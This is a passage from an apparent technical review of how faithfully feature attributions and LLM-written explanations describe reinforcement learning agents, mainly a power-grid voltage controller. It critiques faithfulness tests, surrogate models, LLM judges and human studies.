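In the film reviews, keeping only LIME's top words nearly reproduced the model's confidence, but removing them lowered it only moderately, probably because a long review expresses the same opinion many times. In the sentence pairs, which average only 16 tokens, removing the top words lowered confidence a lot, but keeping only those words was not much better than keeping random ones.

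A feeder with many sagging voltages probably resembles the film reviews. The three listed voltages might be enough to reproduce the action, but so might the unlisted ones. Only the comprehensiveness test would show that the unlisted voltages are enough, because it runs the policy on them without the top three. Jadhav and colleagues report neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness. With 15 background states, each score would take 15 extra runs of the grid agent's small network.

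### Inputs that could not occur

Both tests fill in the removed features from background data, so they can create the same impossible grid states as independent draws. A sufficiency test on Bus 17 and two of its neighbours keeps their sagging voltages and gives the surrounding buses readings from another day. A comprehensiveness test leaves the whole feeder sagging except at those three buses. The agent was not trained on such states, so if its action changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

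*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, the classifier switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A comprehensiveness test on those parts would have wrongly marked them as important.

This distortion can also affect the attributions, because KernelSHAP runs the policy on the same kind of mixed input. The test can therefore seem to support a feature list when the same distortion has made both wrong.

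Sridhar and colleagues measure the distortion by comparing how often the model chooses each class on ordinary inputs and on inputs with randomly removed features. The same check would work for the grid agent's nine actions. If the agent switched on the bank at Bus 24 in 20 per cent of ordinary states but 60 per cent of mixed ones, a sufficiency test for that action would be too easy to pass.

A linear formula, $Wz+b$, can correct the distortion caused by incomplete inputs. It adjusts the model's raw scores $z$ and is fitted so that predictions on incomplete inputs match those on complete ones. For nine actions, it needs only 90 parameters. The correction improved explanations in tests, but those explanations describe the adjusted model, while an operator would still be supervising the original.

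*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a gentler test for text. A language model represents each word as a vector of numbers, and the test sets some of those numbers to zero at random instead of removing the whole word. A word with an importance of 0.8 keeps each number with probability 0.8 in the sufficiency version and 0.2 in the comprehensiveness version. A bus voltage is a single number, so this method has no direct equivalent on the grid.

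Developers can also game the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector for whether an input is complete, contains only the listed words or lacks them. The model can then assign high confidence to its predictions from the listed words alone and low confidence without them, while its predictions on complete inputs stay the same. Nobody is likely to build a grid controller this way, but the result shows that good scores on both tests do not prove that an explanation describes how the model handles ordinary inputs.

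A simulator can test sufficiency using states that can occur. The program would generate many load patterns, keep those in which the three listed readings stay close to their current values, and count how often the agent takes the same action. If the agent takes the same action in 95 per cent of them, the list is enough to predict it in practice. This would not rule out that the agent also uses the unlisted voltages, because fixing three voltages on a feeder largely determines their neighbours.

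### Changing a load and re-solving the grid

Jadhav and colleagues also use a simulator, but to change one listed feature at a time. Suppose the voltage at Bus 17 has the largest attribution. Their program adjusts the load at Bus 17 to move its voltage towards nominal, then solves the power-flow equations for the whole network again. The agent receives the new state $s'$, and the program compares its choice with the original action $a^*$:

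$$\text{Faithful}(j)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\pi(s')\neq a^*\\ 0 & \text{if }\pi(s')=a^*\end{cases}$$

where $j$ is the bus and $\pi(s')$ is the action chosen in the new state. Every state in this test obeys the physics of the network, which is a real advantage over replacing one voltage and leaving its neighbours unchanged.

The top-one score is the share of scenarios in which changing the feature with the largest attribution changes the action. It was 0.89 under heavy load and 0.86 under critical load. The top-three score, which covers all three listed features, rose from 0.52 under light load to 0.81 under critical load and was 0.66 overall. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the attributions are "causally grounded", particularly when the grid is under stress.

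They attribute the rise to the agent becoming sensitive to a few key buses under critical load, whereas violations under light load are mild and spread out. The design of the test suggests another explanation. Under light load, most voltages are already close to nominal, so correcting one barely changes the grid. Under critical load, the same correction requires a much larger change in load, which is more likely to alter the agent's action regardless of the bus. The paper does not report the size of the load changes, so the scores are consistent with either explanation.

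### No test of the unlisted buses

The test never targets an unlisted feature for comparison. If changing the load at any bus under critical conditions altered the action about 80 per cent of the time, a score of 0.81 would be no evidence for the list. DeYoung and colleagues included random rankings to rule out this kind of problem. For the grid agent, the program could repeat the test at every unlisted bus with a load, changing each load by the same amount. That would take roughly 900 power-flow solutions for 30 scenarios, which is a small computation for a network of this size.

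In another experiment, Jadhav and colleagues replaced SHAP with LIME and with simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. Overall faithfulness was 0.65 for SHAP, 0.53 for LIME and 0.46 for gradients. Changing the features chosen by SHAP therefore altered the action more often, which counts in its favour. But changing those chosen by gradients still altered it nearly half the time, so the rate for a randomly chosen bus may be well above zero. SHAP scored 0.74 under critical load in this experiment, not 0.81, and the paper does not explain the difference.

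The procedure covers bus voltages, but four of the agent's 37 features are device states, and changing a load does not switch a capacitor bank or move a tap changer. Elsewhere, Jadhav and colleagues describe a typical list of three as the main cause of the violation plus two "device-related features". If those two are device states, the test as described cannot change them.

The test also misses changes in the agent's action probabilities that do not alter the chosen action. If correcting the voltage at Bus 17 lowers the probability of switching from 0.85 to 0.55, switching is still the most likely action and the attribution counts as unfaithful, even though the voltage had a large effect. Reporting the change in probability as well would fix this. The program must take the agent's most probable action both times, because an agent that samples its actions can choose differently even when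 its input is the same.

### One load moves many voltages

Re-solving the power flow makes the new state possible, but it also changes voltages that the test did not target. On a branching network like this one, a standard approximation for the change in voltage at bus $i$ after a change in load at bus $j$ is

$$\Delta V_i\approx -\left(R_{ij}\,\Delta p_j+X_{ij}\,\Delta q_j\right),$$

in units where the nominal voltage is 1. Here $\Delta p_j$ and $\Delta q_j$ are the changes in active and reactive load, and $R_{ij}$ and $X_{ij}$ are the resistance and reactance of the lines shared by the routes from the substation to the two buses. Reducing the load at Bus 17 raises the voltage at every bus whose route shares a line with its own. Bus 16 shares almost the whole route, so its voltage rises almost as much.

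The test can therefore confirm a mistaken list. Suppose the agent reads the voltage at Bus 16 and ignores Bus 17, but sampling error puts Bus 17 at the top of the list. Reducing the load at Bus 17 also raises the voltage at Bus 16, so the agent changes its action and the list passes as faithful.

To help separate the two effects, the program could also take the re-solved state, restore only Bus 17's original voltage reading and run the policy again. If the agent still chose the new action, the changes at other buses were enough to cause it. Strictly speaking, the mixed state could not occur, but only one of its readings would be inconsistent with the rest.

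### Why top-one can beat top-three

The paper defines top-three faithfulness in two ways. The results section describes it as the share of scenarios in which changing any of the three features alters the action. By that definition, it could never be lower than the top-one score, because the top feature is one of the three. But under critical load, the top-one score is 0.86 and the top-three score is 0.81. Only the methods section's definition, an average across the three features, fits these numbers.

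Using the average, the results for the second and third features can be worked out:

$$\frac{0.86+x_2+x_3}{3}=0.81\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{x_2+x_3}{2}\approx 0.79.$$

Changing the second or third feature altered the action almost as often as changing the top one. All three features may have mattered about equally, or changing the load at almost any bus might have had a similar effect. Testing the fourth and fifth features would help distinguish these explanations. If they also scored close to 0.79, cutting the list at three would be arbitrary.

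The evaluation used 30 scenarios across four load levels. The paper does not report how many were at each level, but the scores suggest there were few. With seven critical scenarios, a top-one score of 0.86 would be six out of seven, and a top-three score of 0.81 would be 17 out of 21 single-feature tests. With seven light scenarios, 0.52 would be 11 out of 21.

If those counts are right, the top-one result under critical load is compatible with a true rate from about 49 to 97 per cent. The rise from light to critical load would be six extra changes of action. Even if all the tests were independent, equal true rates would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

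The program changes only one feature at a time, so its scores don't measure the sufficiency or comprehensiveness of the whole list. A list of three could score 1.0 for the policy that needs all five conditions, even though it omits two of them. If any one condition were enough, the list would score 0, because the other four conditions would still hold after each change and keep the output the same.

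### Training the agent again without a feature

A more drastic way to avoid impossible inputs is to remove a feature before training, so the agent learns to act without it. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, with agents that charge and discharge a battery in an office building with solar panels. The agents had 21 features, including electricity prices, weather and forecasts for the next hour. The study measured profit relative to the building's existing battery control, which scores zero. The table shows results for two training methods, PPO and advantage actor–critic (A2C).

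| Removed before training | A2C profit (€) | PPO profit (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 568.49 | 222.94 |
| Battery charge level | −294.26 | −368 |
| Solar output | 356.62 | 62.38 |
| Current demand | 591 | 436 |
| Current price | 31.03 | 310 |
| Demand forecast | 429.92 | −9,237.12 |
| Price forecast | 332 | 212.28 |
| Humidity | 32.5 | 342.13 |

The battery's charge level mattered to both agents, as expected. Both earned more profit when trained without current demand, and Butt and colleagues conclude that current demand is unimportant to the agents. It may be unimportant for training, but this result does not show that the original agents ignored it. The agents trained without it still had the demand forecasts, which contain much of the same information, and could learn to rely on those instead.

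The most surprising result came from removing humidity, which cut A2C's profit by 94 per cent, about as much as removing the current price, but increased PPO's profit by more than half. Humidity may help predict solar output or cooling demand, but it is hard to see why that would help one agent so much and hurt the other. Chance differences between training runs are a likely cause. The table gives one result per agent and feature, with no spread across repeated runs, so the size of that variation is unknown.

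For an operator, the main limitation of this method is that it measures what an agent can achieve without a feature, not how the existing agent used it. It also doesn't measure a feature's effect on a single decision. A feature that is irrelevant on most days but decisive during a price spike could have little effect on total profit and still belong at the top of the list for that moment.

Butt and colleagues also did not test every feature. They chose the ones they expected to matter most, guided partly by a decision tree trained to imitate A2C. The tree relied mainly on charge level, battery power, current price, the price forecast for half an hour ahead and humidity. They did not remove battery power, temperature, wind, rainfall or air pressure, so the results cannot establish that these features were unimportant.

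The tree earned €29.34, about 5 per cent of A2C's profit. This suggests that a short set of readable rules leaves out most of what makes the agent profitable. Missing features may not fully explain the gap, because the tree also reduced the agent's continuous range of battery currents to charge, discharge or stay idle.

### Simple copies that rely on different features

A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the original, such as a decision tree trained to imitate a policy. People can inspect a surrogate directly, but the features it uses are not always the agent's reasons. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) report a clear case of this in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*.

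Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a decision tree with 100 leaves to imitate their PPO agent, which relieves overloaded lines on a simulated transmission grid by changing which lines, generators and loads connect to which busbars. The tree matched the agent's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test states, compared with 63.3 per cent for a random forest of 100 larger trees.

To compare the features behind these choices, they shuffled one feature at a time across states and measured the effect. The most important feature for the PPO agent was the loading of line 11. For both surrogates, it was the busbar to which one particular grid element was connected. Among groups of features, line loadings dominated for the agent and connections for the surrogates. A top-three list taken from the tree could therefore describe the tree accurately but omit the agent's most important feature.

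The training data may explain part of the difference. The surrogates learned only from states in which at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit, so high loading was less useful for telling those states apart. The current connections also reflect the agent's earlier switching and could help a surrogate predict the agent's next move. One weakness of shuffling is that it can combine line loadings and connections that could not occur together.

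The surrogates also controlled the grid better than the agent. The decision tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for PPO. This result is a good reason to consider using the tree as the controller, since its rules would then directly explain the decisions, but it doesn't make the tree a better description of PPO.

The same gap between imitating a policy and performing well appears in games. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, compressed images from two Atari games into 16 numerical features. They grouped states by their Shapley values and picked one state near the boundary between each pair of groups. They then labeled each of these states with the action the original agent would take and trained surrogates on the labeled states. Ms. Pac-Man, which has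 nine actions, yielded only 36 training examples.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the boundary states and trained surrogates on all the states the agent visited over 1,000 episodes. They also tested a lunar lander with eight physical inputs, such as height, speed and angle. DQN in the table is a training method that estimates the return of each action.

| Study | Agent | Surrogate | Features available | Agreement with agent | Performance |
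|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao | Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | Logistic regression | 16 | 82.9% | Much worse than the agent |
| Qian and Zhao | Road Runner, DQN | Decision tree | 16 | 54.7% | Slightly better than the agent |
| Qian and colleagues | Lunar lander, DQN | Decision tree | 8 | 78.0% | 45.6% of the agent's return |
| Qian and colleagues | Lunar lander, DQN | Logistic regression | 8 | 73.0% | 198.4% of the agent's return |

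Agreement counts every state equally, but a wrong action just before landing can do far more harm than one high above the surface. A surrogate that matches the agent in 78 per cent of states can therefore crash often. For the same reason, high agreement does not guarantee that a surrogate uses the right features in the decisions that matter most.

High agreement can also be trivial. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in the later study chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Its surrogate tree was a single leaf that used no features and agreed with the agent every time. When an agent strongly favours one action, a surrogate can match it without representing how the agent would respond to different conditions.

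Several worked examples in these studies reach an action after checking just three features, but they give only limited support for short lists. In the later Ms. Pac-Man study, one such path leads to a group of 76,141 states, and the PPO agent took the same action in 99.7 per cent of them. Three features were enough to predict the action there, at least among states the agent normally visits. But the linear regression for the same agent used 12 of the 16 features. The number of features depends partly on the type of surrogate, and neither count measures how many the original network used.

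Qian and colleagues also simplified the published trees to a depth of three for legibility, but measured agreement and return on the full trees. A reader sees at most three checks per decision, while the scored trees may make many more. The method does not use Shapley values to choose the surrogate's features, so its results do not test top-three lists either. A direct test would train one surrogate on the three features with the largest attributions, another on three random features and a third on all of them, then compare how well each predicts the agent's actions.

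### When different actions have the same list

A list of influential features can fail to explain why the agent acted differently in two similar situations. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) gives an example from video streaming, where an agent chooses the picture quality of the next few seconds of video. The agent chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another, although the two states had similar recent histories.

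Patel and colleagues used LIME to explain both quality levels in both states. The same kinds of features ranked highest in all four explanations: recent download times, the sizes of recent pieces of video and the amount of video in the buffer. An operator who saw only these features' names would not learn why the agent preferred medium quality in one state and high quality in the other.

The same features could still have scores that differ in sign or size, so an operator would need to see at least the scores. The deciding information could also be further down the list, or in a combination of features that separate scores would not reveal. The example does not distinguish between these possibilities. Patel and colleagues expect other feature-based methods to have the same problem, but they illustrate it with only two states and LIME.

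Shapley values offer a more direct comparison if the second state serves as the baseline for the first. For a chosen output $f$, the attributions then satisfy

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(s_1)-f(s_2).$$

Features with the same value in both states get zero, however important they are to the agent in general. If $f$ is the difference between the logits for medium and high quality, the list explains why the agent's preference changed from one state to the other. A list of three could still leave out important differences, but it would rank features by how much they contributed to that change, which is what needs explaining.

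CrystalBox instead predicts the consequences of each action. It divides the expected return into picture quality, changes in quality and pauses in playback. In the first state, high quality would have led to more pauses, so medium quality had the higher expected return. In the second, high quality carried no such penalty and was the better choice. The operator can see why the chosen action was better in each state, but not which measurements led the agent to choose it. If a faulty sensor had reported the wrong buffer level, the operator would still need an explanation based on features to find the error.

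## Comparing one, three, five and ten features with a language-model judge

To compare lists of different lengths, Jadhav and colleagues put the top one, three, five or ten features into the prompt, generated explanations from each version and had GPT-4o-mini grade them, with no operator taking part. None of the tests that change features and rerun the agent compared list lengths.

The grading follows G-Eval, a procedure in which a language model reasons through a scoring rubric before giving a mark. The judge marked each explanation from 1 to 5 on four qualities, one at a time. An accurate explanation describes the grid, the action and the physics correctly. An actionable one makes clear to an operator what to do next. A complete one covers the condition that triggered the action, how the action works and any remaining concerns. A concise one has no redundant or irrelevant content. The overall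 score is the unweighted average of the four marks. The last column below leaves out conciseness.

| Features in the prompt | Accuracy | Actionability | Completeness | Conciseness | Overall | Without conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.66 | 3.12 | 2.90 | 4.37 | 3.51 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.35 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.15 | 4.19 |
| 5 | 4.12 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 3.83 | 3.88 | 2.98 | 3.57 | 3.77 |

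Jadhav and colleagues explain the pattern as follows. One feature keeps the text short but rarely gives the language model enough information to recommend an intervention. Three features are enough to describe a full causal chain, from the low voltage to its physical cause to the device that can help. Five let the text mention secondary contributors, which makes it more complete but less focused. With ten, the text becomes diffuse, and the language model "may hallucinate connections between weakly-attributed features".

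That last point is a conjecture, since they report no count of invented connections. The prompt could cause these inventions by asking for a causal chain, because a list of ten features then requires ten links, whether or not the policy contains them. The features ranked sixth to tenth are also the most likely to be on the list because of sampling error, since the ranking uses only 80 sampled subsets.

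### Three and five tie without conciseness

On the three qualities other than conciseness, the scores for three and five features add up to the same total, 12.57. Three leads by 0.25 on actionability, while five leads by 0.21 on completeness and 0.04 on accuracy. The preference for three therefore comes from conciseness, which makes up a quarter of the mark, and text tends to get longer as the prompt supplies more features to discuss. An operator dealing with an alarm may well want conciseness to count that much, but an engineer investigating a bad switching decision the next morning probably would not. If conciseness is ignored, giving completeness even slightly more weight than actionability puts five ahead.

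*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes Explingo, another system with this trade-off. Explingo uses one language model to write explanations of SHAP values and another to grade them. Its explanations did particularly well on accuracy and completeness, but were sometimes less concise as a result.

The conciseness marks are hard to interpret. When Jadhav and colleagues compared their three formats, the judge gave the lowest conciseness mark, 3.15, to the ranked list, which is just three bus numbers with their scores. The fixed-sentence template got 3.86 and the generated paragraph 3.96. Perhaps the judge marked the list down for being unhelpful, in which case the conciseness marks that separate three features from five partly measure something other than brevity. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, noticed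 the opposite fault in a GPT-5 judge, whose conciseness scores overly favoured very short answers.

Jadhav and colleagues report no standard deviations, significance tests or number of scenarios for the comparison of k. Their comparison of formats covered 30 scenarios, and the standard deviations for the generated paragraphs ran from 0.38 to 0.60, depending on which quality was rated. If the same figures applied here, the gap of 0.12 between three and five features would be about one to two standard errors, too small to rule out chance. The gaps between three and one (0.64) and between three and ten (0.58) would be much harder to attribute to chance. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that one feature is too few for this judge and ten too many, but it doesn't show whether three or five is better. Jadhav and colleagues did not test two or four.

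Scores for three-feature explanations also vary within the paper. Their overall score is 4.07 in the comparison of sampling temperatures, 4.08 in that of attribution methods, 4.13 in that of formats and 4.15 in that of feature counts. It is 4.23 in a set of 15 critical-load scenarios. Their conciseness score ranges from 3.76 to 4.12. If it had been 3.76 in the comparison of feature counts, their lead over five-feature explanations would have been 0.05.

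The paper is inconsistent about which language model wrote the explanations, and this affects the comparison here too. If it was GPT-4o-mini, the judge was grading its own writing. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for text from the same model family among the known biases of such judges. If it was GPT-4, the result may not carry over to GPT-4o-mini. With the same three features, GPT-4 scored 4.12 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 3.33, so models may also differ in how long a list they can handle. Newer models might explain ten features coherently.

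In the preprint's conclusion, Jadhav and colleagues say that the comparison established three features as optimal. In the revised abstract in *Energies*, they draw three broader insights from this and the other comparisons of settings, but none is about the number of features.

### What the four marks leave out

None of the four rubrics, as published, includes a criterion for whether the features in the text are the ones that moved the policy. In the invented decision from the mathematics section, the top three features accounted for 23 per cent of the net shift. An explanation based on them could still get full marks for completeness by describing the low voltage, the effect of the capacitor bank and the buses to keep watching. The judge's scores therefore cannot show how much an explanation loses by omitting the other 34 attributions.

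Changing the format raised scores without adding any attributions. From the same three features, the ranked list scored 2.46 overall, the template 3.09 and the generated paragraph 4.13. The widest gap was in actionability, where the list scored 1.64 and the paragraph 4.29. The language model had instructions to describe the expected effect and name buses to monitor. Both count toward the actionability score, and the list and template included neither.

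Background knowledge made a similar difference. In the 15 critical-load scenarios, explanations scored 2.80 when the prompt contained no information about the network's layout, devices or voltage limits, and 4.23 when it contained all three. The number of attributions stayed the same, and the gain was about 12 times the difference in score between three and five features.

However, the low score for one feature suggests that the language model did not fill in everything the shortened list left out. Its prompt still listed every bus voltage and described the network, yet completeness was only 2.90, so the text probably stayed fairly close to the selected feature. Switching from SHAP to simple gradients also lowered the overall score, from 4.08 to 3.72, which suggests that the choice of features affects the text. A prompt with no attributions and another with three random features would show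 how much the attributions contribute, but Jadhav and colleagues report neither.

### Bus 24 is not downstream of Bus 17

Jadhav and colleagues' example of the grid knowledge in the prompt, that Bus 24 is "electrically downstream of Bus 17", is wrong for the standard 33-bus network. They built their grid in pandapower, a simulation package whose version of the network comes from a paper by M. Baran and F. Wu, according to pandapower's *Power System Test Cases*. When the buses are numbered from 0, as they are in Jadhav and colleagues' paper, the main line runs from the substation to Bus 17, and Bus 24 is at the end of a short branch that leaves the main line at Bus 2. Bus 24 isn't downstream of Bus 17 when the buses are numbered from 1 either.

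The routes from the substation to Buses 17 and 24 share only the first two lines. By the approximation used earlier for changes in load, a capacitor bank at Bus 24 can therefore raise the voltage at Bus 17 only slightly. On the standard line data, the same reactive power at Bus 12, on the main line, would raise it more than ten times as much.

The mistake carries over into the sample paragraph that attributes the low voltage at Bus 17 to a "downstream lateral branch" and describes the bank at Bus 24 as local support. Unless Jadhav and colleagues rearranged the network, no branch lies downstream of Bus 17. They say the language model needed the full background information to write this paragraph. Explanations written with that information got the highest accuracy score in the paper, 4.33.

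The paper does not state whether the judge received the same description of the network. If it did, it would have marked the error as correct; otherwise, GPT-4o-mini would have needed to know the branch layout to catch it. Either way, a high accuracy score may mean only that the text agrees with the prompt. The error could affect all four values of k equally, leaving their ranking unchanged. But an explanation with more features is likely to include more statements about how buses relate to one another, so accuracy may be more overstated at five and ten features than at one. Solving the power flow with the bank on and then off would directly show how much the bank raises the voltage at Bus 17.

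The attribution to Bus 17 could still be right. Bus 17 is at the far end of the main line, where voltages are among the lowest when demand is high, so the agent may have learned to treat low voltage there as a sign of heavy load everywhere and to respond by switching on whichever bank is off. The language model would then have replaced the real explanation, a learned association, with a physical mechanism that does not exist.

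### How fluent text fills the gap

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes descriptions, which restate attribution scores in words, from narratives, which add cause-and-effect links between the features and the decision. Shapley values do not contain those links, so the language model has to supply them from the rest of the prompt or from its training. When the list omits most of what influenced the policy, the model can still join the remaining features into a story that shows no sign of the omission. In the invented decision, the story would link a low voltage at Bus 17 to an idle capacitor bank and leave out the 24 neighbouring voltages.

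In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models supply such links when they have every attribution. They trained one agent to balance a pole on a cart, using four features, and another to land a spacecraft, using eight. The prompt contained the state, the action, the full attribution vector, the effects of each action and a list of common mistakes. Experts scored the explanations of 15 states per task from 0 to 2 for soundness, meaning that the physics and logic are right, and for fidelity, meaning that the text gives the most influential features as reasons.

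| Language model | Soundness, pole | Soundness, lander | Fidelity, lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1.78 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

GPT-4o, a larger model in the same family as the one Jadhav and colleagues name in their method section, often made mistakes with only eight features. A typical mistake was to claim that firing an engine corrects a tilt when it makes the tilt worse. The two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, made almost no such mistakes, so a stronger model may solve much of this problem. Repeated rounds of criticism and rewriting also helped, raising GPT-4o's soundness score on the lander to 1.84, and training on 500 checked examples per task raised Llama 3.1 8B's to 1.90.

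In the rewriting procedure, an explanation gets full marks for fidelity if it is sound and mentions the two features with the largest positive attributions. It can therefore omit a feature that counted strongly against the action, like the tap changer in the toy policy, without losing marks.

Language models can also rely on memorized knowledge of a well-known task. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues asked GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 to explain 44 failed landings, then removed every mention of the lander from the prompt and reversed the way it presented the state. Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct but scored as well or better on the other five measures, including helpfulness and coherence. DeepSeek-R1 improved on all six. The differences were fairly small and GPT-5 was the judge, but the results suggest that a reader could not tell from the quality of the writing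 which explanations matched the data less well.

The 33-bus network is a standard benchmark, so a language model's training data may describe its weak spots. Randomly renumbering the buses and updating the network description to match would test whether the model relies on that data. If accuracy fell while the other scores stayed about the same, some of the original explanations probably drew on it.

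### Judges and partly correct explanations

Belouadah and colleagues also compared the experts' scores with those of three language-model judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which decided by majority vote. The judges gave the same soundness score as the experts for 76 per cent of 198 explanations. A judge that always gave full marks would have agreed with the experts 75 per cent of the time, because the experts gave full marks to 148 of the explanations. However, the judges ranked the language models in much the same order as the experts, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for checking a single explanation.

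The judges were weakest on explanations that were only partly right. Of those the experts had scored 1, they recognised one of 12 for soundness and 3 of 20 for fidelity. They also rated more than 18 per cent of the unsound explanations as fully sound. Belouadah and colleagues attribute this partly to a "fluent partial correctness bias", in which the judges tended to overlook vague or missing effects when a well-written explanation got others right. A paragraph based on a top-three list is likely to have the same mix of correct and missing effects, and Jadhav and colleagues relied on a single smaller judge without comparing its marks with human ones. They cite a rank correlation of about 0.51 between G-Eval and human ratings, but that figure comes from text summaries.

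A plausible explanation can overturn a judge's correct decision. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on questions about images. The judges accepted 36 to 39 per cent of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added.

The wording of the question also matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three judges rate explanations of requests that were each refused for several reasons. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a 4 or 5. An explanation whose advice would work was rated above one whose advice would fail only 56 to 62 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. One judge reached 97 per cent when asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed.

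For the grid agent, running the policy on changed readings answers the equivalent question without a judge.

High marks also do not guarantee that an explanation is useful. Lukassen and colleagues tested explanations of electricity forecasts, written by a pipeline whose texts had averaged 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 on G-Eval. Language models stood in for non-expert readers and estimated the size of each forecast's error. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time when given the attributions and the forecasting model's track record, and 39.2 per cent when also given the written explanation, a difference well within chance. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and when a forecast came from unusual inputs, they appeared to make the readers less likely to flag the forecast as unreliable.

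In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini used explanations based on the highest-ranked evidence to predict how a question-answering model would respond to an altered question. Fixed-template explanations helped it substantially more than versions that a language model had rewritten. Jadhav and colleagues' judge preferred the generated paragraph to the template, but it graded the text rather than using it to make predictions.

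Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, evaluate explanations without a judge by turning them into rules. If an explanation says the agent takes a certain action when one reading is low and another is high, their program applies that rule to recorded states and counts how often it gives the agent's real action. When several rules match, the program weights them by how often the agent took each action under those conditions. Applied to the grid, the method could build rules from one, three, five and ten features and find where adding more stops improving the predictions. That would measure what a longer list adds to a reader's understanding of the agent, which G-Eval does not measure.

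Terra and colleagues use fixed templates for their explanations because the three language models they tried left out part of the data. If a language model writes the explanation, a program can at least check its claims about each feature. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP results. This would catch a paragraph that presents the tap changer's opposing influence as support for the action. A further check against all 37 attributions would be needed to detect that the paragraph omits a large influence.

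### Adding interactions to the prompt

Even a longer list leaves out how features combine. Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) added that information to the prompt in *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*. Their system uses DeepSeek-R1 to explain a tree-based model, not a reinforcement learning agent. The model uses 12 features to predict the error rate of a proposed light path through an optical network.

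The simpler prompt contained all 12 attributions and a request for a short explanation. The other prompt added interaction values for pairs of features. It also included instructions to describe the two or three most influential features and to consult the interactions if a feature's effect contradicted engineering knowledge. Two experts rated 40 explanations from each prompt without knowing which prompt had produced them. "Scope" means that the explanation highlights the most important aspects of the SHAP results.

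| Measure | Attributions only | With interactions and a structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| In scope | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Correctness received one more favourable rating out of 80, and scope received five more. Usefulness improved more than either, but the interactions may not be the reason, because the second prompt also explained how to read the signs and set out a structure for the answer.

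One example shows how much those instructions could matter. The number of spans (sections of fibre along a path) had an attribution of −0.0033, meaning that the path's having only six spans lowered the predicted error rate relative to the baseline. With the simpler prompt, the language model claimed that more spans tend to reduce errors. With the structured prompt, it attributed the lower error rate to the low number of spans, which makes engineering sense. It could have corrected the mistake without any interaction data. Testing the structured prompt with and without that data would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the interactions.

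Interactions are harder to obtain for the grid agent because it is a neural network. Software can calculate interactions exactly for tree-based models but generally has to estimate them for neural networks. The 80 subsets that Jadhav and colleagues sample are too few to determine all 666 pairwise interactions. Estimating only the three pairs among the listed features would be much easier, but would miss any interaction with an unlisted feature.

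## Experiments with people who read the explanations

Experiments with people can show what an operator would do after reading a list of features, which scores from a language model cannot. These experiments measure at least four things: whether readers like an explanation, how fast they decide, how well they can predict the model, and whether they notice bad advice. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. For someone who can override an agent, noticing bad advice usually matters most.

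None of the experiments below varied the number of features shown to people supervising a reinforcement learning agent. The closest ones used a fixed list of five or six features, and the ones that varied explanation size used simpler models.

### Five features beside a sepsis dose

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. It causes low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The best doses are uncertain. The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system trained on the records of 17,083 patients, suggests a dose of each treatment.

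*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a list of five features changed how much an AI's dose recommendations influenced doctors. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose both doses for the next hour. In one arm, the doctors saw only the patient's data. The other three arms added the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with the five features. Every doctor worked in all four arms, with different patients in each.

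| Information added | Shift in fluid (ml/h) | Shift in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) | Time per case (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI's doses and five features | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

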